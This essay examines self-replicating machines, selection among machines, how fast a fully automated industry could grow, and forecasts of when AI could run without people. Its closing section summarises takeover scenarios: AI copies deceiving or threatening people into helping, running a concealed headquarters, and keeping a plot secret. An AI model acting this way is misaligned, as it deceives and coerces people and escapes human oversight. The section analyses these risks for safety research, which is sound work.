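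Evolution changed only the settings of an existing chip. A manufacturer had made the chip, the mains powered it, and Thompson chose the task and the scoring.

In 2000 Hod Lipson, whose laboratory later made the Truss Links, and Jordan Pollack went a step further at Brandeis University by turning evolved designs into physical robots. Their program started with 200 empty designs and added or altered bars, motors and simple control circuits over several hundred generations. A simulator scored each design by how far it moved. A 3D printer then made the bodies of three successful designs, and people snapped in the motors. One robot travelled about as far as the simulator had predicted, but the other two travelled much less than predicted. People supplied the goal, printer, plastic, motors and power, and the robots did none of the building.

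In 2015, Luzius Brodbeck, Simon Hauser and Fumiya Iida ran selection on physical robots instead of simulated ones. A robot arm glued motorised cubes together into small robots, a camera measured how fast they moved, and software bred the next ten from the results. After ten generations, the fastest robots were more than twice as fast as the fastest in the first generation. People had made the cubes, the glue and the arm.

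Later work has copied more of biology. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024) mentions a system of real robots that models breeding, death and rebirth, using paired genes that can mutate. It also explains that this kind of research can't show how replication first arises, because people design the replicator.

*Robot Evolution* argues that evolving robots could be dangerous long before they were as intelligent as people. Animal-level intelligence might be enough if many robots worked together, as ants and wasps do. That seems right for robots that could multiply on their own, but these robots couldn't, because none of them could make a motor.

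The method has probably had more influence on software. Google's AlphaEvolve combines redesign with evolution, as a language model proposes the changes and selection acts on the results. If machines ever improve without people, they may well use something similar, since 250,000 mostly random attempts would be impractical in a factory.

### Selection for what machines need

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen think selection would be dangerous even if the designers meant well. Their argument, "substrate-needs convergence", is about machinery that maintains itself, learns and no longer needs people. The "substrate" is the physical material the machinery is made of. The argument has four main steps.

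1. The machinery consists of many parts that wear out, and it keeps replacing and changing them.
2. Each part affects its surroundings in ways that no designer can fully predict.
3. Some of these effects help the parts to last or get copied, so parts with such effects become more common, whatever goals the designers had.
4. Machines need different conditions from people. Chip making, for instance, uses great heat and poisonous chemicals, and water and oxygen corrode metal. Over a long time, the machinery would make the world better for machines and eventually unliveable for people.

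For example, suppose one type of coolant pump leaks a vapour that protects nearby machines from rust but kills plants outside. Factories with this pump break down less, so they produce more, and the industry builds more factories like them. This doesn't require any machine to aim at killing plants, so the argument differs from the more common worry that an intelligent AI would seek power as a means to its goals.

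The third step needs heredity. If the leak is a defect in one pump, it disappears when that pump wears out, just as the bent arm of von Neumann's machine does not reappear in its offspring. Selection can build only on differences that the industry records in a design file, a control program or a rule about which pump to order. The industry would record many differences, but far fewer than the first two steps suggest.

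Selection among machines could also be slow. At five years a generation, a type of machine with the same 10 per cent advantage as the mutant bacterium would need more than 700 years to go from one in a million to half the population. Designers that noticed the advantage could spread it much faster by copying it, but they might also notice the dead plants.

The most serious objection is that a single coordinated system might prevent such selection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a system with this much control a singleton, and in 2004 he argued that it could steer evolution away from bad outcomes. Such a system could keep one master copy of each design, scrap any machine that differed from it, and decide how many of each to build. Variants would then have no way to multiply by their own success. An animal's immune system does something similar when it destroys abnormal cells.

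Landry and Ellen reply that the controlling system would itself consist of changing parts, and that it could never track all their effects on the world. Bodies have a similar problem controlling their own cells, and sometimes get cancer. But the system could stop accidental variants from spreading without tracking every effect. It would only have to compare each design file with the master copy, which takes little computing power and is almost perfectly reliable.

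Their reply is stronger against a system that keeps redesigning its machines. Every new design would have effects that no test had covered, and the system might approve the leaking pump because its factories ran so well. It could avoid this by never changing anything, but then it couldn't adapt when an ore ran out. Even with coordination, people would be protected only if the system valued what they need, because a singleton could kill the plants on purpose.

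No such system exists at present. Rival companies in several countries make the world's chips and robots, and each of them copies whatever sells.

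## How fast could a fully automated industry grow?

Companies can build new factories only as fast as they find people to build and run them. If machines did all of that work, most of what they made could go into more machines, and industry would grow as fast as its equipment could reproduce. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates that a fully automated economy could double in about a year with today's production methods, while physical output now takes decades to double.

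### Von Neumann's growth model

John von Neumann also worked out how fast an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces. The economy in this model must make everything it uses, so it has complete closure by assumption, unlike his self-copying machine, which drew on a reservoir of ready-made parts.

Binder combined this model with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

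The calculation needs three sets of numbers:

- A, the inputs that an industry uses up per unit of output, such as the electricity in a tonne of aluminium;
- K, the capital (equipment and buildings) that it needs per unit of yearly output;
- d, the share of that capital that wears out each year.

Let x be the list of every industry's output, and r the rate at which they all grow. If people consume nothing, then

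(I − A)x = (r + d)Kx

The left side is what remains of each product after the industries have used some of it up. (I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged.) The right side is the new capital needed to replace what wears out and to expand at rate r. If all the industries depend on one another, only one value of r satisfies the equation with every output above zero, and it is the fastest growth rate the economy can sustain.

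An economy with only two products shows how this works. The numbers are invented.

| To make one unit of | Machines used up | Chips used up | Machines needed as capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Chips | 0.1 | 0 | 3 |

Suppose the economy makes 100 units of machines a year, which requires 5 units of chips. Making the machines uses up 20 machines and making the chips uses up 0.5, so 79.5 are left. The factories hold 115 machines as capital, 100 for making machines and 15 for making chips. If a tenth wear out each year, replacing them takes 11.5 machines, which leaves 68 for expansion. Dividing 68 by 115 gives a growth rate of 0.59 a year. The new machines start producing at once, so the doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by 0.59, or 1.2 years.

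If a unit of chips needs 30 machines as capital instead of 3, the factories hold 250 machines, replacements take 25, and 54.5 are left for expansion. Growth falls to 0.22 a year, and doubling takes 3.2 years. The economy still makes 5 units of chips for every 100 machines, but the chip factories now hold 60 per cent of the capital. A product that is small by weight or number can therefore slow the whole economy if making it requires enough equipment.

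### Binder's results

Binder used American tables for 2017 covering about 400 industries. He assumed that robots and AI replace every worker and that production methods otherwise stay the same. The table adds one complication at a time, with factories running day and night except during maintenance.

| What the estimate includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
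| The cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in building and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Some output going to consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

The growth rate depends heavily on working hours. With free labour and the hours that American factories keep now, it would be 0.61 per year. If production never stopped, it would be 1.38, and the economy would double in six months. Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between continuous running with stops and without them.

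Robots and computing make little difference in the central case because he expects them to be cheap. He assumes a robot body costs $30,000 and works around the clock. He also uses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that a million billion operations a second could match a human brain. A server, including its share of the data centre, would cost $425,000 and replace about 130 office workers, or roughly $3,300 per worker.

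If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 per year and doubling takes 18 months. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a shorter account for general readers, Binder (2026) writes that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly. His figures show a drop of about 40 per cent, although growth would still be far faster than in any economy to date. Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power needed to match the brain spans a factor of 10,000, so computing could cost much more than ten times the central figure. But the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly.

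#### Ores and energy

Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's equipment would take about as much copper as has been mined so far. The ore's copper content would fall from about 0.5 per cent today to 0.37 per cent, so each tonne of metal would need 1.4 times as much mining equipment. But metal mining is a small part of the economy, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

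Oil is a bigger problem because people have already extracted about half of what is recoverable, and the rest could not support an economy five times the size of today's. At the costs projected for 2030, an economy that ran entirely on solar power with four-hour batteries would grow at a rate of 0.45 a year, and one that ran on nuclear power at 0.50. Four hours of storage would not last a night, so a solar economy would need more batteries or have to stop some factories after dark.

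These figures make the third row of the table look optimistic. Binder gets 0.70 by doubling the capital needed for mining, which he means to cover both poorer ores and the switch away from fossil fuels. His separate estimates for solar and nuclear power are much lower. An economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would probably take closer to 18 months to double than 12, even without construction delays.

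#### Delays and consumption

A factory produces nothing while it is under construction. If it takes a year to build, the first materials sit idle for a year and the last for almost no time, so the average delay is about six months. The table assumes a six-month delay for buildings and one month for equipment. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

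In the last row, people keep a share of the output. Under a standard economic model of how much a society would save, a little over half of the output goes back into growth. The United States today consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest replacing worn-out capital. More factories would be of little use without workers to run them, which is why the economy grows so much more slowly than its equipment would allow.

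### Starting from today's economy

These growth rates apply to an economy that already specialises in reproducing itself. Machinery would have to rise from about 1 to 17 per cent of American output, and construction from 5 to 20 per cent. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services, and too few of the machine tools that make other machines, to grow that fast.

Binder modelled the change with a simpler table of 71 industries. In this model, electricity generation would take about four years to double after full automation became possible, and two more to double again. Electricity grows slowly because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Investors would compete for machinery and builders, so prices of physical goods would rise at first, and factories might hire more people for a while. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens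 of millions within a few years. Denain and Rivière expect robot output to stay near its present trend until new factories open.

### How soon could a robot pay for itself?

A simpler way to estimate the speed is to compare a robot's price with the value of its work. A robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker and runs all 8,760 hours of the year does about $263,000 worth of work. If it costs $30,000, it pays for itself in about six weeks.

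Today's robots would take longer. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) put the cost of a humanoid at about $100,000, which it would earn back in four and a half months. If the robot worked at a quarter of a person's speed for half of each day, payback would take three years, and many of today's humanoids are slower and less durable. Costs should fall as production grows. If each doubling cuts the cost by a fifth, as happened with solar panels, a thousandfold increase in production would bring it down to about $10,000.

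Robots could take longer than six weeks to double in number, even if a buyer can recover the price of one in that time. The payback is that quick because a factory already exists to make the robot and human wages set the value of its work. Doubling the number of robots would also require twice as many robot factories, mines and power stations. And with so many robots available, an hour of labour would no longer be worth $30.

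### Three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, allows for better technology and describes growth in three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, who might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that it could advise them as they worked. Davidson and Hadshar guess that workers would become twice as productive and companies three times as productive, and that twice as many people would do manual work. Together, these changes would multiply output about tenfold. This estimate may count some gains twice, since the most productive companies presumably owe part of their lead to better workers.

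In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which machines are so small that they can copy themselves very quickly. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. This comparison makes fast doubling look easier than it would be, because flies and rats draw on a reservoir of food made by other organisms, while an industry with full closure would have to start from rock and sunlight.

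For the start of the second stage, they make two estimates of the doubling time.

The first estimate compares what factories produce with the capital they use. In 2022 American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of capital, so it would take about two years to produce value equal to its capital. (Forethought mistakenly prints both amounts in billions. A single advanced fab costs more than $5.4 billion, but the ratio is still correct.) Running factories at night and having AI manage them would shorten this to about a year or less.

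The second estimate starts from a robot's payback time. A $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in five months. The need to build new factories for the robots, and to build them quickly, raises the doubling time to one or two years. Cheap AI labour in design and management then lowers it to about a year.

These estimates agree with Binder's estimate but are not fully independent of it. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method, and they give less weight to the second. They also state their conclusion inconsistently, as "on the order of a year" in the main text and "a few years" in the appendix. A doubling time of one to several years seems a fair reading of the evidence, provided that machines can do all the work.

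### Could chips hold everything back?

*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, written by a Samsung engineer, predicts much slower growth. The world's capacity to make advanced chips is growing by about 14 per cent a year, so it doubles in a little over five years. The engineer guesses that capable humanoid robots and AI doing all office work at ten times human speed would raise growth only to 17 or 18 per cent over the next two to three years. Capacity would still take more than four years to double. Suppliers of lithography parts can expand only gradually, concrete needs about a month to reach full strength, and some equipment has to run for weeks or months before its faults appear.

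Binder argues that the chips and robots needed for automation are a small part of total output. In the fastest-growing economy, data centres account for 0.5 per cent of output, robots for 1.4 per cent and electronics for 6.4 per cent. If an industry uses 1 per cent of all capital, making its product ten times as capital-intensive raises total capital use by only 9 per cent.

Slow construction also limits growth less than one might expect, because an industry can start many fabs at the same time. A fab takes two to four years to build, so its materials sit unused for one to two years on average. *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes a case in which this delay is two years for every building in the economy and six months for all equipment. The economy still grows at a rate of 0.46 a year, doubling in 18 months.

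The two forecasts cover different periods, so they conflict less than they seem to. The engineer starts with today's chip industry and looks two or three years ahead. Binder's growth rate applies after machines have had time to expand every supplier. Chips could easily slow growth for the first few years and matter much less later.

How long the early shortage lasted would depend on companies such as ASML. In *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*, van Gerven (2026) reports that ASML could meet only about half the demand for its machines at the peak of the Covid boom. It has since expanded, and its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, promised in May 2026 to avoid becoming a bottleneck "by all possible means". That promise would be very hard to keep in an automated economy, where demand for its machines would double every year or two.

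The problem may also not show up in Binder's tables. They describe American industries, and no American company makes EUV machines. Each industry is also an average over many products, so a part that only one firm can make hardly affects the figures. Binder found similar growth rates for other rich countries, but those tables divide each economy into only 45 industries, so rare suppliers are even harder to see in them. His calculation is good evidence that chips need not take up much of the economy's capital, but much weaker evidence about how quickly machines could learn to do what ASML's suppliers do.

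### When one task in 20 still needs people

Machines might also be unable to do some jobs at all. Binder replies that people freed from other jobs could do them. If one task in 20 still needs people, and everybody moves to those tasks, 20 times as many people will be doing them. Production could then grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers. At 14 months per doubling, this would take about five years. Binder expects that somebody would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then.

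The reply assumes that people can switch jobs. Many could learn to fit cables or replace pumps within a year or two, but fewer could learn to polish EUV mirrors. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that a skill other workers cannot learn limits an economy much as a fixed amount of land does. If the last task needed a thousand specialists and nobody could train more, moving a billion other workers to it would not help.

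Trammell and Korinek also describe a model in which output requires many different tasks and extra work on one cannot easily make up for a shortage in another. In the strictest version, where every task is equally necessary, halving the share of tasks that need people doubles the amount the economy can produce. If 5 per cent of tasks still need people, the limit is 20 times the original output, and at 2.5 per cent it is 40 times. To keep doubling every 14 months after reaching the 20-fold limit, the economy would have to automate half of its remaining human tasks every 14 months. The last of these tasks might be the hardest to automate, as Lee expects.

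Binder's reply is a good answer to the claim that a few hard-to-automate jobs would prevent rapid growth. But premise 4 would still be false as long as any necessary task needed people, however large the economy became.

### The assumption of full automation

These growth rates all depend on machines being able to do essentially all the work in mining, manufacturing, construction and power. Binder writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and he accepts that they may be right.

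He argues that an AI that could do every remote job would already be good at spatial reasoning and real-time control, so it could probably operate a robot too. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. These examples support Cotra's view that better control matters more than better hands. But a person can maintain a remote-controlled arm and correct its errors, and a fully automated industry would need machines to do that too.

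Binder thinks slow adoption would delay the explosion by only a few years. Regulation could be a bigger obstacle, but a country that banned the robots would fall behind one that allowed them, so he expects some country to go ahead. The input-output tables cannot support this political prediction.

Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is. That seems right, and even the possibility depends on the assumption about automation. The tables show how much equipment it takes to make more equipment when people run it, so they contain no evidence about whether robots can do those people's work, such as rebuilding a pump.

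### Copying and improving

In Binder's calculation, machines multiply without changing, and the robots never get better at their jobs. The industry as a whole replicates itself without self-improvement or Darwinian evolution. Binder kept technology fixed to show that rapid growth does not need new inventions.

Trammell and Korinek distinguish automating production, which lets machines replicate, from automating research, which lets them improve. If machines can replace people throughout production, the growth rate depends mainly on how many machines one machine can build in a year. If that output stays the same, the number of machines grows exponentially. If research keeps raising it, growth speeds up, and the number of machines might double in the first year and triple in the second.

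Forethought estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before better technology doubled their growth rate. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take six months each, and the following three would take three months each. If this pattern continued, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so something would have to interrupt it, most likely a shortage of energy or materials.

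Automating research without automating production may add little to long-run growth. In one standard model, new ideas get harder to find, so technology can keep advancing only if the number of researchers keeps growing. With typical estimates for the whole economy and a population growing by 1 per cent a year, technology advances by about 0.33 per cent a year. If machines take over research but people still do production, the rate rises to only 0.5 per cent, because the supply of machines still depends on human workers.

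A large burst of progress could come before full automation. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI programs were as efficient as the brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could have run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. Research on chips and software has also been far more productive than research in general, which is why two of the three feedback loops might accelerate without robots. This burst could produce the robots needed for full automation, and growth by copying would then begin.

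Cotra expects lasting growth to require new science, and at these speeds it would be needed soon. The Earth's surface receives at least 5,000 times as much energy from sunlight as people now use. If energy use grows in step with output, output could double about 12 times before using all of it. At 14 months per doubling, that would take 14 years.

The closest thing to natural selection in these calculations occurs among the machines' owners. Binder compares two countries that start out equal. One reinvests everything and grows at a rate of 0.8 a year, while the other reinvests half and grows at 0.4. The first produces about twice as much as the second after two years, and about five times as much after four. If neither changes how much it reinvests, the first country eventually controls most of the world's machines, even though both countries' machines are identical.

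## When could AI do without people, and what would that change?

Binder's growth rates apply once machines can do all the work, and his tables give no date for that. Cotra and Lee have both tried to forecast when AI will become self-sufficient, meaning it could keep making copies of itself if every human died. Their forecasts are decades apart.

### Ten years or fifty?

In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. She kept her ten-year forecast when she debated Lee in June. Lee gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10 per cent chance of existing within 20 years. His median forecast was 50 years, and he saw a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

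Lee has written about robots for years and finds that they nearly always take longer to spread than people expect. Six years before the debate, he went to see Starship's delivery robots at George Mason University, which were boxes on wheels that brought people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship is now far bigger, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs and human helpers cost too much for a business with thin margins. He doesn't think the robots needed any major breakthrough to spread.

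Lee draws a similar lesson from self-driving cars. About ten years ago, Waymo's software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly, but it was very hard to predict how long the company would need to reach 99.99 per cent, which meant making a hundredth as many mistakes. The software now works, but Waymo still needs years to build up its fleet. Once a humanoid prototype has all the necessary human abilities, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

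A simple calculation gives a similar answer. If factories made 1,000 such robots in the first year and doubled their output every year, they would reach a total of 100 million in about 17 years. If they started with 16,000, the number of humanoids made in 2025, it would take about 13 years, or about seven if output kept doubling every six months, as it has recently. Lee agrees that manufacturing growth is quite predictable once it starts, but he and Cotra disagree about whether today's humanoids are good enough to count as the start.

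Cotra's forecast assumes that companies will automate AI's software and its physical supply chain at the same time, and that AI will get much better at learning unfamiliar tasks from a few attempts. She also doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI can do the work. AI companies like new technology and face little regulation, and they could take over the work of suppliers that automated too slowly. Adoption that fast is plausible for data centres and chip designers, but less so for power grids, which governments regulate heavily, or for the thousands of companies that supply ASML.

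Lee said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he thought it would have too few bodies to use them. News that AI is getting cleverer faster than expected therefore supports Cotra without directly contradicting Lee.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

People who disagree about when "powerful AI" will arrive often mean different things by the term. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) therefore defines three levels of automation by what would happen to an industry's output if all its human workers stopped. The numbers in this table are invented, with the output of people and AI together set at 100.

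| Level | Definition | Output of AI alone | Output of people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below adequacy | Output falls to zero without people | 0 | 5 |
| Adequacy | AI alone can just barely produce something | 1 | 5 |
| Parity | Losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people | 30 | 25 |
| Supremacy | Output would rise without people | 105 | 1 |

Farming is still below adequacy because no tractor can run a farm. Yields would fall to zero without people, though they would probably also fall by well over 90 per cent without machines. Chess is past supremacy because a human partner adds to a chess computer's costs without improving its play.

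Cotra applies the scale to AI research and to AI production, which makes six milestones. Production covers everything that goes into making and running AI, including chips, fabs, fab equipment and power stations. Production adequacy is slightly weaker than self-sufficiency. Suppose a tenth of all AI chips wear out each year, and machines working alone could replace only a fifth of those. Production would be adequate because machines could still make some chips, but the AI population would shrink.

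In April 2026, Cotra thought AI was not yet adequate at research. She expected that if AI agents replaced all human researchers, the agents would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she expected adequacy in the next couple of years, and wouldn't have been totally shocked to learn that AI had already reached it. She expected parity perhaps a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year, around 2031.

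Production would come afterwards. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that the AI systems that came out of this process could learn mining, electrical engineering and chip making from far less data than today's systems need. Reaching the three production milestones would then mainly require putting AI in enough places and making enough robots and other machines for it to control. Reaching them would still take a lot of work, including nearly everything that Lee expects to take decades.

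By November the research forecast already looked slow. METR, where Cotra works, had investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. METR thought AI was probably the main reason progress was still so fast, though its public report leaves out most of the evidence it found most informative.

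Cotra estimated how much more research work it would take to double the rate of AI progress. AI improves through better methods and more computing power. If each had contributed half of past progress, and computing power kept growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computer experiments. If these matter equally and the computing available for experiments doesn't change, tripling the pace takes nine times as much work. She allows for a range of four to nine, then settles on about ten because good ideas get harder to find. This is very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure, about 12.

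If AI speeds up research tenfold, researchers would lose about 90 per cent of their productivity without it. Farmers would lose about as much without machines, and farm machinery is still below adequacy. To know whether AI research has reached adequacy or parity, somebody would have to test how much the AI could do with no researchers, and no company has a reason to try that while its researchers are still useful.

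### Forecasts that leave out physical work

METR's findings also persuaded other forecasters. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define this roughly as the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI, which is slightly beyond Cotra's research parity. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

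They estimated the date in several ways. Simple extrapolations, for example of how quickly AI is getting better at choosing promising experiments, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They also took their older computer model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date in those futures was February 2027. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a large speed-up less than a 4 per cent chance.

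Their forecasts have moved a lot in both directions. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group had just pushed its date for superintelligence back to 2034. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the new evidence points to earlier dates, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little below 50 per cent.

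A larger panel gave much later dates in April and May. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about AI that could outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. The median date among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, was 2047.

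The panel answered months before METR's report, and its near-term forecasts already looked cautious. Its median forecasts were that, by the end of 2026, the longest software task AI could complete 80 per cent of the time would be three to four hours long. METR published a result of three hours and six minutes while the survey was still open.

| Forecaster | What AI would be able to do | Includes physical work? | Forecast |
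|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Sustain and copy itself without people | Yes | More likely than not by 2036 |
| Lee | The same | Yes | Under 10% by 2046, median about 2076 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Replace the best human AI researchers | No | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | Automate all white-collar work | No | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical job | No | 80% before 2100, and if so, median 2050 |

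Only Cotra and Lee forecast the event on which the argument about machine evolution depends. Even if an AI could do all office work, companies would still have to adopt it, and it would then have to spread to physical jobs. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander uses "diffusion gap" for the time between AI being able to do 90 per cent of office jobs and actually doing half of them. He gives it an even chance of lasting less than ten years. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that AI will spread only as fast as people and institutions can adapt, however fast the technology improves, because each industry needs further inventions to make use of it.

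Replacing people in physical jobs also requires time to make the robots. Denain and Rivière's most optimistic estimate was that the world could be making 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. Suppose AI then depended on 30 million people in physical jobs and each robot could replace one of them. At that rate, robots could replace them all after three years of production, by the end of 2033, which is well within Cotra's ten years.

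But factories that make 10 million robots a year can keep 30 million working only if each lasts three years. If the robots wore out after a year, there would never be more than 10 million working. The calculation also assumes that nobody else buys any, and that by the end of 2027 AI can control robots well enough to create the demand. Cotra's date therefore looks possible, though almost everything would have to go right for AI to meet it much earlier. If robots stay as fragile as they are now, Lee's date is easier to believe, even if AI automates all office work next year.

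### Counting the people AI needs

Cotra's figure of tens of millions of people is a guess. Working out the number each year would show whether the world was heading towards her forecast or Lee's.

It would be difficult to count the workers AI depends on. If a power station supplies both a data centre and a town, the town would still need many of the station's workers if the data centre closed. During the debate, Clara Collier pointed out that it is hard to separate the chips and energy that AI uses from the rest of the economy. Company payrolls would also give too high a figure, because a plant with 1,000 employees might be able to run with 200. And some workers matter far more than others. A shortage of couriers would slow deliveries, but if the few people who can polish the mirrors for an EUV machine disappeared, nobody could make another machine.

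A more direct measure would be how long each kind of site can run after its staff leave. Fanuc's robots could work unsupervised for up to a month, but ASML's engineers deal with machine faults every day. If that time rose from days to years at every step in the chain, including construction, AI would be nearly self-sufficient.

Some companies already keep such records for mental work. OpenAI sorts its coding agents' work into six phases of research, from choosing directions to reporting results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the agents took on more work across these phases between January and August, but rarely did high-level planning. In June they did less work in total than people, but by September OpenAI was recording 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. These figures measure how much agents do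 alongside people, not how much they could do alone. No one has published anything comparable for the chain from quartz mines to power stations.

Lee and Cotra would both watch several simpler signs, including how many humanoids factories make and how capable they are. Lee would look especially at the cost of buying and repairing them, and Cotra at the quality of their hands. Cotra would move her date later if general-purpose robots stopped improving. Lee would move his earlier if the number of humanoids grew quickly, even if they weren't very good. If robotics advanced but companies still bought few humanoids, Lee would conclude that people were keeping an essential role alongside more specialised machines.

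### Stanford's tracker

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* offers another way to look for production without people. It measures the share of each dollar spent on a product that ends up with the owners of capital, such as machines and software, rather than with workers. This measure, called the "network-adjusted private capital share", includes every supplier in the chain.

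For example, suppose a robot sells for $100. The company that assembles it pays $20 in wages, spends $60 on parts and keeps $20 as the return on its capital. The parts makers pay $24 of their $60 in wages, keep $36 and buy nothing from anyone else. Capital's share of the price is $20 plus $36, or 56 per cent. If the assembler replaced all its workers with machines it owned, and the price stayed the same, the share would rise to 76 per cent. It would reach 100 per cent only when the parts makers had no paid workers either. The lab describes 100 per cent as a full self-replication loop.

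In mid-2026 the tracker showed no movement towards one. The share for electronics was flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any industry was flat and below a peak from earlier in the century. The lab rated both as neutral evidence. It also tracks ten other signs of very rapid growth, and saw no decisive evidence overall. Five of the ten were neutral, and three, including electricity generation, pointed mildly towards rapid growth. Capital's share of all income and the share of business assets made up of software and research both pointed strongly towards it.

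The two strong results are weaker than they sound. The lab compares recent figures with the level around 2010, so anything that has kept rising since then can count as strong evidence. Both of these shares were rising long before companies had useful AI agents.

The capital share is also an imperfect measure of how much machines need people. If a chip company raises its prices, its profits may push the share up while the same people do the same work. The share could reach 99 per cent while a few poorly paid workers still did jobs that no machine could do. Companies might also keep paying people they no longer needed, which would hold the share down. The tracker would probably show a broad replacement of workers, but it couldn't show whether the last necessary ones had been replaced.

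### Does needing people make AI safe?

Cotra works on the risk that AI systems might take over the world, and she chose self-sufficiency partly because it is connected to human extinction. AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would soon run out of power and spare parts. An AI that wanted to survive would therefore have a strong reason to keep people alive until then.

Dependence on people gives some protection, but how much depends on the AI's goals and how well it judges its own position. An AI that could achieve its goal in a week might disregard what happened afterwards. Another might wrongly conclude that it could manage alone, an easy mistake to make because no industry has ever run without people. Dependence also wouldn't stop a person from using AI to design a deadly virus.

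An AI could also gain power over people without killing them. Cotra thinks AI systems might take over the world and keep firm control while people still did important physical jobs. The AI systems could then persuade or force people to build whatever they lacked, perhaps in secret. She therefore argues that people should work on ways to control AI before it becomes self-sufficient. She also suggests watching for AI that tries to depend less on people, since that might be an early sign of an attempted takeover.

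In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky describes how such an attempt could start. He assumes that AI systems with roughly human abilities and no bodies are working together against people, and leaves why they would do so for later essays. Using an earlier estimate by Cotra, he calculates that the computers used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equal in number to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

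The AI copies could earn money by trading or inventing things, then recruit people through lies, threats or sincere promises of better treatment later. These helpers would rent buildings and servers, which would attract little attention because they would legally belong to people. The copies could use these sites as a headquarters for designing weapons, setting up robots and recruiting more helpers. By the time anyone understood the threat, the headquarters might be too well defended to attack.

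The headquarters would still need chips, electricity and spare parts from outside, so Karnofsky's AI systems are far from self-sufficient. But they could buy these things as any company does. A technician in Taiwan who repairs an etching machine doesn't know who will use the chips. Needing people's work limits an AI's power only if those people know they are working for it and can refuse.

The number of people an AI needs therefore matters a great deal. Cotra says a takeover becomes much easier to imagine once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, because a small group of willing or frightened people might be enough. A smaller group can also keep a plot secret more easily. Suppose each person who knows about it has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 37 per cent with 1,000 people, but only about one in 22,000 with 10,000 people.

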